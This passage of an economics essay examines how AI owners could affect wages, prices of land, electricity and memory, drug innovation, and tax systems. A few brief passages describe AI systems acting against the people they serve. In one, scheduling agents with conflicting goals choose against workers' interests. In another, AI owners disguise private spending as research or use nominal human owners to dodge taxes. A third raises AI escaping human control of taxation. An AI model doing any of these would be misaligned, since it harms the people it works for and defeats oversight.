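Human services are also a luxury in this example. When there are five machine-made goods per person, someone with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buys no human services, while an extremely rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on them. Hubmer found a similar but much weaker pattern among American households.

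Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run. One reason is that human services aren't the only things that will stay scarce. People might spend their money on beaches, minerals and patented products too. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of US GDP, while all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent. Lawsuits, advertising and war could also take up any amount of money, and rival AI owners could spend any amount on security.

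Human services also take up the buyer's time. Many people would refuse a free ticket to a dull play because they have something better to do that evening. If machine-made entertainment becomes extraordinarily good, a human concert might not attract an audience even if it were free.

Trammell's most convincing argument is that inventors keep raising the limit on how much satisfaction machines can provide, which the formula fixes at 10 units. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and telephones, could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would then spend nearly everything on songs. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today, because competitors kept introducing new drinks.

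Trammell admits that work people value because a human does it might be an exception. People pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger computers play. But a few stars could earn most of the money spent on such work, and a high labour share would then do little for typical workers.

Trammell's second term, 1 − e^(−L), describes a human taste that an AI owner might not share. Without that term, an AI owner would buy no human services however rich it became. If people do 20 per cent of all spending and AI owners buy nothing from people, labour's share is just under 20 per cent even when people devote 99 per cent of their spending to each other's services. Trammell also points out that, once machines can build machines, one person who never stops accumulating capital could drive labour's share to zero. An AI owner that always wanted more computing time would be such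 a buyer.

An AI system might still acquire a taste for human work. Developers train AI systems on human writing, which is full of admiration for singers and athletes, and they could also deliberately train a system to value human work. Trammell's argument about time would apply less to such a system, because it could send one copy to a concert while the others kept working. But a million copies could also listen to the same recording, so they might need only one orchestra.

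An AI owner without such a taste could still have practical reasons to hire people. It might need a human signature on a contract, or a witness whom a jury would believe. Demand for this work would depend on laws and people's attitudes, and could disappear if these changed.

### Comparative advantage and a living wage

People could still have something to sell even if AI systems did every job better, because they can gain from trade by doing the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 60 pages of reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one page or cook one meal. The robot gives up three pages of writing for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. If the robot's owner gives the person two pages for a meal, the owner saves a page and the person gets twice what they could have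 written in that hour.

Trammell uses the example of Italians, who earn more than they would if they were alone in the world, even though everyone else together far outproduces them. In the simplest models, wages even rise once machines can do everything people can, because people can still do all they could before and now have more to trade for.

But the same reasoning limits the wage. The robot's owner won't pay more for a meal than it would cost to have the robot spend three minutes cooking it. If a robot costs $200 an hour, that comes to $10, so a cook who needs an hour to make the meal could earn up to $10 an hour. If robots become plentiful and cost $2 an hour, the cook can earn at most 10 cents an hour. Jackson and Kanik reach a similar result for workers whom AI can replace. These workers all keep some job, but their wage can't exceed the price of the AI that does the same work, so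 it falls as AI gets cheaper.

The theory does not tie this wage to the cost of living. At 10 cents an hour, someone who needs $30 a day for food and housing would have to work 300 hours a day. Cheaper robots would make some necessities cheaper, but food and housing also require land. An employer may not even offer the 10 cents, because hiring a person has costs beyond the wage. If supervising and insuring a cook and correcting the cook's mistakes costs 12 cents an hour, the robot is cheaper even if the cook works for free.

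People could refuse such wages and trade only with each other. This limits how badly they can do, but only if they still have the land and tools to support themselves. Ricardo describes a farmer who employs 100 men and finds that he could produce more by feeding horses the food that supports fifty of them. He buys the horses, and those men lose both their jobs and the food. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), a reply to Ricardo and others, Senior accepts that machinery can lower the general level of wages when a machine uses up more of what workers consume than it produces, as in Korinek's model. The farmer can make this exchange because he owns the farm. If the men owned it, they could refuse the horses, or use them and have more food for themselves.

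## How AI buyers change prices and products for people

Workers who keep good wages can still become poorer if AI owners bid up the prices of what they buy. How far the price of a good rises depends mostly on whether anyone can make more of it. Suppose a valley has 100,000 acres of usable land, and its people spend $100 million a year renting it, or $1,000 an acre. AI owners then start spending $200 million a year on land there for data centres and solar panels. Total spending is now $300 million for the same 100,000 acres, so the rent rises to $3,000 an acre. If people still spend $100 million, they can rent only a third of the land they had before.

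Land is a fixed factor here, as in Korinek's model of people and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), he and Joseph Stiglitz explain why such factors matter for workers. When machines replace workers, wages fall at first. If firms can produce all the other inputs they need, they produce more of them until wages recover. If they also need land, its price rises instead, and landowners can gain permanently at workers' expense. In his 2018 slides, Korinek calls the scarcity of such factors the mechanism that endangers humanity.

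The economist Amartya Sen studied what happens to people who own nothing scarce when prices rise. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he says each person has an endowment, such as a field or the ability to work, and calls the range of goods they can get in exchange for it their entitlement. People starve when their entitlement doesn't include enough food, which can happen even when the shops are full.

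Amartya Sen estimated that about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. He calculated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. War spending had brought a boom to Calcutta, where soldiers and factory workers had money for rice. The price of rice there nearly tripled between December 1942 and August 1943, while farm labourers' wages rose far less. Later historians, including Cormac Ó Gráda, argue that the harvest was worse than Sen believed. But a bad harvest doesn't explain why farm labourers and fishermen starved while Calcutta's factory workers, many of whom got subsidised rice, did not.

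AI owners wouldn't eat rice, but they could make it more expensive by buying farmland, or the natural gas that fertiliser makers use.

### A pay rise that buys less

Suppose a worker earns $100 a week and spends $40 on scarce goods, such as housing, food and energy, and $60 on manufactured goods. Then the wage rises by 20 per cent, manufactured goods halve in price and scarce goods triple. The worker's old basket of goods now costs

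3 × $40 + 0.5 × $60 = $150

This is 1.5 times as much as before. The new wage is $120, so it buys 20 per cent less of the old basket.

The loss is greater for people who spend a larger share of their budget on scarce goods, as the poor usually do. After the same pay rise and price changes, a household that spent 60 per cent of its budget on scarce goods can buy 40 per cent less of its old basket, while one that spent 20 per cent can buy 20 per cent more.

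However, few people would keep buying the old basket. If the worker still spends 40 per cent of the wage ($48) on scarce goods, the worker gets 60 per cent less of them than before, while the other $72 buys 2.4 times as many manufactured goods. Whether the worker is better off depends on how well manufactured goods can replace scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0 means that people keep buying the two kinds of goods in the same proportions when prices change, and an elasticity of 1 means that the share of their budget they spend on each kind stays the same.

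| Elasticity of substitution | Change in the worker's standard of living |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −20% |
| 0.5 | −4% |
| 0.6 | about 0 |
| 1 | +17% |

Substitution can therefore turn the loss into a gain, but it is often difficult for necessities, at least at first. A 10 per cent rise in the price of electricity reduces use by only about 1 per cent in the short run, according to earlier research cited in Watten, Bistline and Blanford's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026). People also need a minimum amount of food and shelter. If the worker in the example couldn't cut back on scarce goods at all, those goods would take up the whole $120.

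### Household electricity bills

The effect of data centres on power bills is some evidence of how AI buyers affect prices. But people and companies own the data centres, and many of the centres also run ordinary websites, so the effect isn't due to AI alone.

*Rising Electricity Rates*, an issue brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, reports that 53 per cent of Americans in one poll blamed data centres for higher electricity prices by early summer 2026, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Household rates had risen by 33 per cent since 2019, but general inflation explains most of that. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, reported by Utility Dive (2026), found that the average price for all customers was only 3 per cent higher than in 2019 after adjusting for inflation.

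Researchers who have tried to isolate the effect disagree about whether data centres raise or lower electricity prices. Watten and colleagues estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household rates by 3.5 per cent between 2015 and 2024. This is possible because a grid has large fixed costs, which a new customer can help to pay. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its power lines and 5 cents on generating each kilowatt-hour. If it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, it must charge 15 cents for each. If a data centre buys another 250 million, the lines cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10, and the price can fall to 13 cents. The price can stay below 15 cents as long as generation costs less than 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

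Watten and colleagues reached the 3.5 per cent estimate by using the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would go. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow highways, and data centres tend to follow the cables. The planners of 1947 can't have been responding to today's power prices, but states with long highways may differ in other ways, such as having more room for wind farms. Simpler comparisons in the same paper show almost no effect.

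Other studies find small increases. A working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimates that data centres raised household electricity prices by 2.1 per cent between 2010 and 2024, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The increase was 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities, and the paper found none at cooperatives. A University of Southern California study found that doubling a utility's data-centre capacity was associated with a 0.62 per cent rise in household prices, or less than $1 a month, according to an NCEA brief that shares an author with the study. By contrast with the Massachusetts paper, this rise was mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities, with no significant effect at investor-owned ones.

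Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimate that data centres added $1.70 a month to the bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, as Nordqvist reports in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). They attribute to data centres about 4 per cent of the increase in household prices between 2020 and 2025, and 15 per cent of the increase in industrial prices. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) estimated an increase of 35 cents a month or a decrease of $2, depending on how it weighted the data, and neither was clearly different from zero. A large national effect on household bills before 2026 therefore looks unlikely, but the studies can't yet establish whether data centres slightly raised or lowered those bills.

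Some people may also pay more than the average. Data centres paid only 38 per cent of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025, according to a Cornell study summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Residents paid most of the other $5.13 billion. Spread evenly over roughly 130 million US households, that $5.13 billion would be about $40 each a year, but CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share.

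The effect on wholesale prices is clearer. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the firm that independently monitors PJM, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of the charges from four auctions to data centres. Households won't pay all of this, since factories, offices and data centres pay these charges too.

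Much of the $29.4 billion comes from forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion, including $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. Customers may therefore pay for AI's expected demand even if those data centres never open.

In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics attributes about $11 of the $114.50 to data centres' effect on the auctions. Most of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, which jumped in January. Data centres may have raised that price too, but the $11 doesn't include any such effect (Utility Dive, 2026).

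### Memory chips

Computer memory prices rose much faster than electricity prices. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Samsung was charging $239 for a 32-gigabyte memory module that had cost $149 in September. In January 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by another 55 to 60 per cent that quarter.

AI processors use memory made of stacked chips. The memory manufacturer Micron has told investors that this memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory. A factory that makes one more gigabyte for AI must therefore make about three fewer for laptops and phones. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

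The timing and the manufacturers' explanations suggest that AI caused much of the increase. Its share is harder to estimate because memory sells on a world market, so economists can't compare places that had an AI boom with places that didn't. Prices would probably have recovered somewhat anyway, because manufacturers had cut production after a glut in 2023, when Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won. The cost to most households is modest. Paying $90 more for the memory in a computer that lasts four years adds just under $2 a month.

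### New supply, and who gains from high prices

Companies can produce more electricity and memory, so neither is a fixed factor. High prices give companies a reason to build more power plants and chip factories, which should bring prices down again. Suppose AI owners triple total spending on a good, as they did with land in the valley, while people spend as much as before. If each 1 per cent rise in price draws 1 per cent more supply, the price rises by 73 per cent instead of tripling, and people can buy 58 per cent of what they bought before instead of a third. If producers can expand at constant cost, the price doesn't rise and people can buy as much as before.

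Past electricity prices give some support to this optimism. In the second half of the 20th century, US demand for electricity grew while its inflation-adjusted price fell. More recently, prices have tended to fall in states where demand grew, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026). The laboratory warns, however, that the situation in PJM may mean the past is a poor guide to future prices.

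New power supply takes time to build. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), which uses county data from 2010 to 2024, finds a lag in building power capacity three years after the first data centre arrives. Watten and colleagues list current obstacles including a backlog of orders for gas turbines, a shortage of transformers and tariffs on Chinese solar panels. PJM expects its summer peak demand to rise from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) warn that constraints outside the market stop new supply from arriving quickly enough. High prices can do little to ease those constraints.

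A delay matters more when demand grows quickly. If a power plant takes three years to build and builders respond only to current demand, demand growing by 3 per cent a year will have risen by 9 per cent before the plant opens, and demand growing by 20 per cent a year will have risen by 73 per cent. If AI owners reinvested most of their returns and their demand grew that fast, a shortage could last for many years even as new plants opened. Builders could plan ahead, but they would risk building for AI demand that never came, and other customers might have to pay for the unused plants.

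Owners of scarce goods gain while high prices last. Suppose a hydroelectric plant that costs $20 a megawatt-hour to run sells its power for $50. A new data centre forces the grid to turn on a gas plant that costs $55 to run, and the price for everyone rises to $55. The hydroelectric plant's owners now earn $5 more per megawatt-hour. According to EconoTimes, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper estimates that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 per cent nationally by 2025, and that roughly half of the extra money paid to generators would go to plants like the hydroelectric one.

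The effect on the valley's people likewise depends on who owns the land. If they own all of it, they collect $200 million a year by renting two thirds of it to the AI owners. They have less land to use but much more money, and each could refuse to rent out their own plot. Tenants pay the higher rent and receive none of this income. About two thirds of American households own their homes, which protects them from rising rents but not from rising food prices. People who own neither land nor shares have only their labour to exchange, which is the position Sen described.

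### Inventing for buyers with money

AI buyers could also change which products exist. Developing a product costs roughly the same however many people buy it, so companies prefer to invent things for large markets. Economists call this the market-size effect. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and earns $50 per patient, so it needs 20 million paying patients to break even. If there are only 10 million, no company will develop it for profit, however ill the patients are.

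Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested whether larger markets lead to more new drugs in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), using the ageing of the American population. When the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, while the market for drugs that young people take shrank. Drug companies couldn't have caused this change, because the boomers had been born long before. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent larger market led to about 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues found a much weaker effect in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (2015), about 0.23 per cent more new drugs for each 1 per cent increase in market size. Both results suggest that fewer new drugs would be developed for a market that shrinks by half, but they imply very different sizes for the drop.

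The size of a market depends on the amount of money in it rather than the number of people. Neglected tropical diseases, such as sleeping sickness and river blindness, affect more than a billion people, most of them poor. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2002 that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Cystic fibrosis affects only about 40,000 Americans, but because insurers could pay, a company developed a drug for it that went on sale in 2019 at about $300,000 a year.

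Public and charitable money can partly make up for a missing market. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit, helped develop a pill for sleeping sickness that European regulators endorsed in 2018. The pill probably arrived decades later than it would have if the patients had been rich, and its development depended on donors who cared about strangers.

### When human goods would lose out

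Companies could still have reason to invent things for people if AI owners did most of the spending, because a fall in the human share of spending doesn't by itself shrink the market for human goods. If people's share falls from 70 per cent to 10 per cent while the economy grows tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, their spending rises from 70 units to 100. If spending on the billion-dollar drug grows in proportion, the drug earns about $1.43 billion, and companies have more reason to develop it than before.

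The human share can still matter indirectly, because AI owners might compete for the same researchers, laboratories and computing time. If their bidding raised the cost of developing the drug above $1.43 billion, nobody would develop it for profit, even though the human market had grown. AI could also make research much cheaper, which would make more products for people worth inventing. The net effect depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than AI owners' demand for it.

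If a few rich shareholders owned most of those 100 units, companies would have good reason to invent things for those shareholders, and everyone else's diseases might become as neglected as sleeping sickness.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that an economy designed around AI could stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive, because other products would be more profitable. This seems unlikely for goods like bread as long as people can pay the full cost, including land and energy, since even a small profit is enough to keep some company in business. When Micron stopped selling memory to consumers, other manufacturers still did. The danger is greater for goods with high fixed costs and few customers. If a water system costs $1 million a year to maintain, each of 10,000 customers pays $100. With only 2,000 customers, each would have to pay $500, and the system might close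 if they couldn't.

An AI owner could help pay such fixed costs by using the same system as people, as in the electricity example. It might instead build its own, as some data-centre developers already plan to do with private grids. People would then not have to compete with it for power from the public grid, but it would not help pay for the lines.

### Technology built for other buyers

People sometimes benefit from products that companies developed for somebody else. The drug company Merck originally sold ivermectin to treat parasites in livestock. The drug also works against river blindness, and since 1987 Merck has given it away to people with the disease. Eflornithine, a failed cancer drug, could cure sleeping sickness, but its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients couldn't pay. Production resumed in 2001, after doctors campaigned for it and shortly after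 a cream containing the drug went on sale for unwanted facial hair.

AI owners would probably pay for research into cheaper solar panels, batteries, chips and robots. People could use many of these too, because a design costs little to copy once it exists, unless a patent or secrecy prevents copying. But AI systems have no bodies to treat, so they would be unlikely to pay for a malaria vaccine for their own use. Medicine would benefit mainly from better tools, such as faster computers and laboratory robots, and somebody would still have to pay for using them to help patients.

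Korinek expects the goods that machines buy to get cheaper faster than the goods that people buy, because the latter take more human labour to produce. The market-size effect would widen this gap if AI systems became the richer buyers, since more research would go into making their purchases cheaper. Cheaper solar panels would still lower a family's power bill, but they would do little to lower its rent.

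## What can be taxed when AI systems earn and spend

If governments could tax what AI owners earn or spend, they could compensate people for lost wages and higher rents. Taxes in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, averaged a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, according to its *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). The table breaks down the average for 2023, the latest year with complete data, and shows what an AI owner would pay if it reinvested all its income.

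| Tax | Share of revenue | What the AI owner would pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | Only on the pay of people it employs |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | Nothing, unless the law treated it as a person |
| Value-added tax (VAT) | 20.5% | Little, because businesses reclaim VAT on what they buy |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8% | Some, for example on fuel |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | Little, while it can deduct new equipment |
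| Property taxes | 5.1% | The full amount on land and buildings |

Taxes on work fund a large part of government. Social security contributions fall mainly on wages, and most personal income tax also comes from wages in all 29 countries that gave the OECD a breakdown. Together, these contributions and the income tax on wages provide well over a third of all revenue. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, counting taxes on retirement income, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Some countries rely less on taxing work. Chile, Croatia and most poorer countries get around half of their revenue or more from taxes on goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*.

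*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone in OECD countries. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $90,000 a year, including $30,000 in tax, with software that costs $20,000. If the $70,000 it saves becomes profit taxed at 25 per cent, the government gets $17,500 from the firm instead of $30,000.

An AI owner that reinvested its profit would pay less than 25 per cent in tax. If it spent all its after-tax earnings on new equipment and could deduct the whole cost at once, it would pay no tax. If it had to spread the deduction over five years and its earnings grew by 20 per cent a year, it would pay about 9 cents of each dollar it earned.

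### Taxes on work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider two stages of automation. In Stage 1, machines do nearly all the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, AI systems also consume most of the output. They don't claim that either stage is certain.

Taxes on work would fade in Stage 1. Let α be capital's share of output, so that 1 − α is the labour share, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when a tax reduces their take-home pay. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

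R_max / Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

A government can't collect more than the whole of wages, so revenue can never exceed the labour share. It stays somewhat below that because people work less when the tax is high. If ε is one half, the results are:

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |
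| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

The rate climbs because, once labour contributes little to output, people can work much less without reducing output or total wages by much. These are upper limits, and few governments would want to approach them. A government could still collect as much money as before if the economy grew enough. For the maximum revenue to stay the same while the labour share fell from 60 to 5 per cent, output would have to grow to about nine and a half times its original size.

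Even while people still earn wages, AI agents may make it harder to tell whether taxing those wages does good or harm. In *Welfare-Opaque Income*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) study workers whose hours are set by an AI agent, such as one that assigns shifts for a delivery platform. Economists usually assume that people choose their own hours and stop when another hour's pay is no longer worth the effort. Under that assumption, working slightly less because of a tax leaves them almost no worse off, beyond the tax itself.

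That assumption fails if the agent serves the platform. Suppose it schedules a courier for 50 hours a week, and the last hour pays $20 after tax, but the courier would want at least $26 to work it. If a tax rise leads the agent to drop that hour, the courier is $6 better off. Another courier, who gets too few hours, would have worked the same $20 hour for $14, so losing it leaves that courier $6 worse off. The tax office sees the same fall in income in both cases.

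Zhang and colleagues tested five AI models in 4,500 runs, asking them to choose among invented combinations of hours, income and fatigue. When told to serve the worker, the models picked the best option almost every time. When given conflicting goals, Claude mostly kept to the worker's best option, GLM mostly chose lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly chose higher ones, and Qwen erred in both directions. The options were artificial, so the experiment can't show how large such errors would be in real jobs. But a government that didn't know which model was choosing people's hours couldn't even guess the direction of the error. AI-held wealth avoids this problem because no human worker earns the income.

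### Taxes on people's consumption

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to replace taxes on work in Stage 1. Suppose someone has $100 in savings and earns $100. Under a 25 per cent consumption tax, they can buy goods worth $160 and the government gets the other $40. A 20 per cent tax on both their savings and their wages would have the same result. In general, a consumption tax at rate τ_C is equivalent to a tax of τ_C / (1 + τ_C) on wages and existing wealth, so it still raises money when wages disappear.

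A consumption tax also doesn't penalise people for waiting to spend. If someone invests $100 at 6 per cent, it grows to $574 in 30 years. A tax that takes a third of each year's return cuts this by 44 per cent, to $324, while someone who spends the $100 today pays nothing. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same fraction from both. Savings pay for new machines, so in Korinek and Lockwood's model it is better to tax consumption than the ordinary return on capital.

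In the version of the model without labour, a government could bring people close to perfect equality by taxing consumption at an enormous rate and sharing the revenue equally. In practice, people would evade such a tax or find ways around it. For example, they might wash dishes by hand because the tax made dishwashers too expensive. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow some tax on capital income to supplement it. They would also tax land, radio spectrum and other fixed factors heavily, because a tax can't reduce their supply.

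A consumption tax would not need an extreme rate to fund the US government today. By Korinek and Lockwood's rough calculation, a rate of 37.5 per cent could replace every other tax, since US taxes come to about 25 per cent of GDP and consumption is about two thirds of income. If people consumed only a fifth of income, the same calculation would give a rate of 125 per cent.

In Stage 2, a consumption tax raises less as spending shifts from people to AI owners who can deduct what they buy. Suppose the economy produces 100 units and the tax is 20 per cent. If people consume 60 units, the government collects 12. If they consume 20 and AI owners spend the rest on deductible equipment, it collects 4. If the economy then tripled in size with the same shares of spending, revenue would return to 12, but that would be only 4 per cent of output, and the government might be competing with AI owners for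 the same land and energy.

### Consumption recorded as a business expense

Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxing what AI owners consume would be the best policy if it were possible. They argue for taxing AI capital instead because they assume that a consumption tax on AI owners isn't possible.

Suppose a company owned by an AI system buys computing time for $1 million. It uses $300,000 of this to serve customers and $700,000 to search for large prime numbers, which the AI enjoys. If the company declared the $700,000 as consumption, it would owe $140,000 under a 20 per cent consumption tax. It also couldn't deduct the $700,000 from its profit, so it would owe another $175,000 in profit tax at 25 per cent. It would owe neither amount if it reported the search as research.

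Human owners also claim private spending as a business expense, but a tax inspector can ask whether a company yacht serves the business or the director's family. An AI owner's private projects might run on the same chips as its paid work and look much the same from outside. For some spending, such as new copies of itself, there may be no distinction between private and business use, which is why Korinek's earlier model used a single concept, absorption.

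Proposals to tax AI services often leave this gap open by design. Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, only when consumers buy them. Exempting businesses makes sense in Stage 1, because a tax on business inputs discourages production. They also advise against taxing computing hardware for now. (The article discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) For Stage 2, they suggest taxing only the robots that AI systems own. But that would give those AI systems a reason to find people willing to become the robots' legal owners in name only.

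### The harvesting problem

If a government can't tax what AI owners consume, it can take part of their capital each year. Taking more gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree.

In their model, a single AI system owns all the capital, K. Each unit of capital becomes A units a year later, counting both the new output and what remains of the old machines. The AI system spends d per unit on its own purposes, which the government can't tax. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest and gives it to people, who have no other income:

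K_{t+1} = (1 − τ)(A − d)K_t and c_t = τ(A − d)K_t

Here c_t is what people consume in year t. The AI system spends the same fraction of its resources on itself whatever the tax, so its growth depends on the tax only through the factor 1 − τ. People's satisfaction in a year is the logarithm of their consumption, which means that a 1 per cent increase is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. They value each year's satisfaction at β times that of the year before. Leaving out everything the tax can't change, their total satisfaction is

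ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

The part with ln τ is the benefit of taking a larger share every year, and the part with ln(1 − τ) is the cost of slower growth. The total is highest when

τ = 1 − β

Economists often estimate that people discount the future by about 4 per cent a year, so β is about 0.96 and the best tax rate is about 4 per cent. The AI system's productivity and aims don't affect this rate.

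Suppose the AI system's $1,000 of capital grows to $1,250 in a year, and the system spends $50 on itself. A 4 per cent tax on the remaining $1,200 gives people $48 and leaves the system with $1,152. A 20 per cent tax would give people $240 in the first year but leave the system with $960, less than it started with. After about nine years, the lower tax would give people more each year than the higher one.

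The 4 per cent rate applies to the whole stock of capital, like a wealth tax, so it takes a larger share of the return. The $48 is about a fifth of the $250 the capital earned. If the capital earned only 5 per cent, the same tax would take about four fifths of the return, and the stock would shrink by about 3 per cent a year.

The 4 per cent figure also depends heavily on the logarithm. If an extra dollar loses value faster than the logarithm implies as people get richer, they should take more now, because growth will make them rich later anyway. Under one standard assumption of this kind, with capital growing by 20 per cent a year before tax, Korinek and Lockwood get about 11 per cent. The model also leaves out land and other fixed factors, which a government could tax at nearly 100 per cent without reducing investment.

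The least convincing assumption is that an AI owner wouldn't react to the tax. In the model, the tax doesn't apply to what the AI owner spends on itself, so a real one might respond to a higher rate by spending more on itself and investing less. In the model, the government can also always collect the tax.

Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment published with the chapter, doubts this last assumption. He asks why AI systems would "allow" people to tax them if people no longer control them. If people do remain in control, he thinks taxing capital would be easier than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, although standard theory advises against much of this. He argues that countries keep these taxes partly because they make the economic system seem legitimate, and that this reason would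 strengthen if the owners of AI grew enormously rich.

In a case between Weinzierl's two, an AI owner that made its own decisions might still need the state to protect its property, and the state could refuse to do so if the owner didn't pay its taxes.

### Moving abroad

An AI owner might accept a country's laws and still avoid its taxes by moving to another country. Faivre and Cen warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that taxes on electricity or water could lead AI companies to do their computing in other countries. Virginia recently approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

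Copying an AI system to another country may take only minutes, but the copy needs chips and power there. Moving an existing data centre is expensive, but building the next one elsewhere may cost little extra. The most advanced chips become obsolete in two to three years, by Wossnig's estimate. A country that taxed computing equipment much more heavily than its neighbours could therefore lose much of its tax base within a few years, as owners installed replacement chips elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood call for international coordination, which would help only if few countries stayed out to attract data centres.

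A government could instead tax sales to customers in its own country, wherever the computing happens. Wossnig simulates an economy of 2,000 households in which a foreign company supplies the AI and charges local firms a licence fee worth about 13 per cent of output. Local firms deduct the fee from their profit, so the ordinary profit tax does not apply to it.

| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands at the end |
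| --- | --- | --- |
| No special tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on revenue from AI | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on the licence fee, with the money paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots have to be where they work, but most of the lasting profit comes from the AI. Moving four fifths of the computing abroad did not change tax revenue in the long run, because the profit was leaving the country anyway.

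Like an AI owner, the foreign company spends little of its profit on what local people sell and uses much of it to buy more of the country's capital. Taxing its revenue raises money and slows these purchases. The country has more options if the owner is a resident. In that case, a 5 per cent wealth tax also reached the AI profit in Wossnig's simulation.

Wossnig assumed the size of the licence fee rather than estimating it. In the main version of the model, the foreign company can spend its profit only on local assets, so the ownership figures are probably too high. A 30 per cent tax on the fee would also exceed what most tax treaties allow. The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the numbers. But even the tax on AI revenue depends on the AI company having local customers, so it would raise nothing from AI owners that sold only to each other abroad.

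Taxing each token would be a poor substitute for taxing revenue. Wossnig reports several objections by Dave Friedman to a proposal by the investor Mark Cuban. AI companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Token prices have also been falling about 200-fold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10 per cent of the price when a million tokens cost $10, but 2,000 per cent a year later, when they cost 5 cents.

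### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, DC, already gets much of its revenue from computing equipment. The county claims the world's highest concentration of data centres, which provide almost 40 per cent of its tax revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) gives an expected total of $1.3 billion for the year. The data centres occupy less than 3 per cent of the county's land, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation from the county's economic development office.

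The county has used some of this money to lower its property tax rate, which fell from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to county figures in the Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Do Data Centers Increase Your Taxes?*, an advocacy page. On a house worth $700,000, the difference is $2,380 a year. Homeowners' bills haven't fallen by the full amount, because their houses have become more valuable. In 2026 the rate stayed the same, but county officials expected the average bill to rise by about $141, the Blue Ridge Leader reported.

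Loudoun County profits from data centres partly because they create few permanent jobs for their cost. New workers often bring children who need schools, and an earlier boom that added about 1,000 people a month strained the county's services. Data centres pay the county $26 in tax for every dollar of services they use, according to the same advocacy page.

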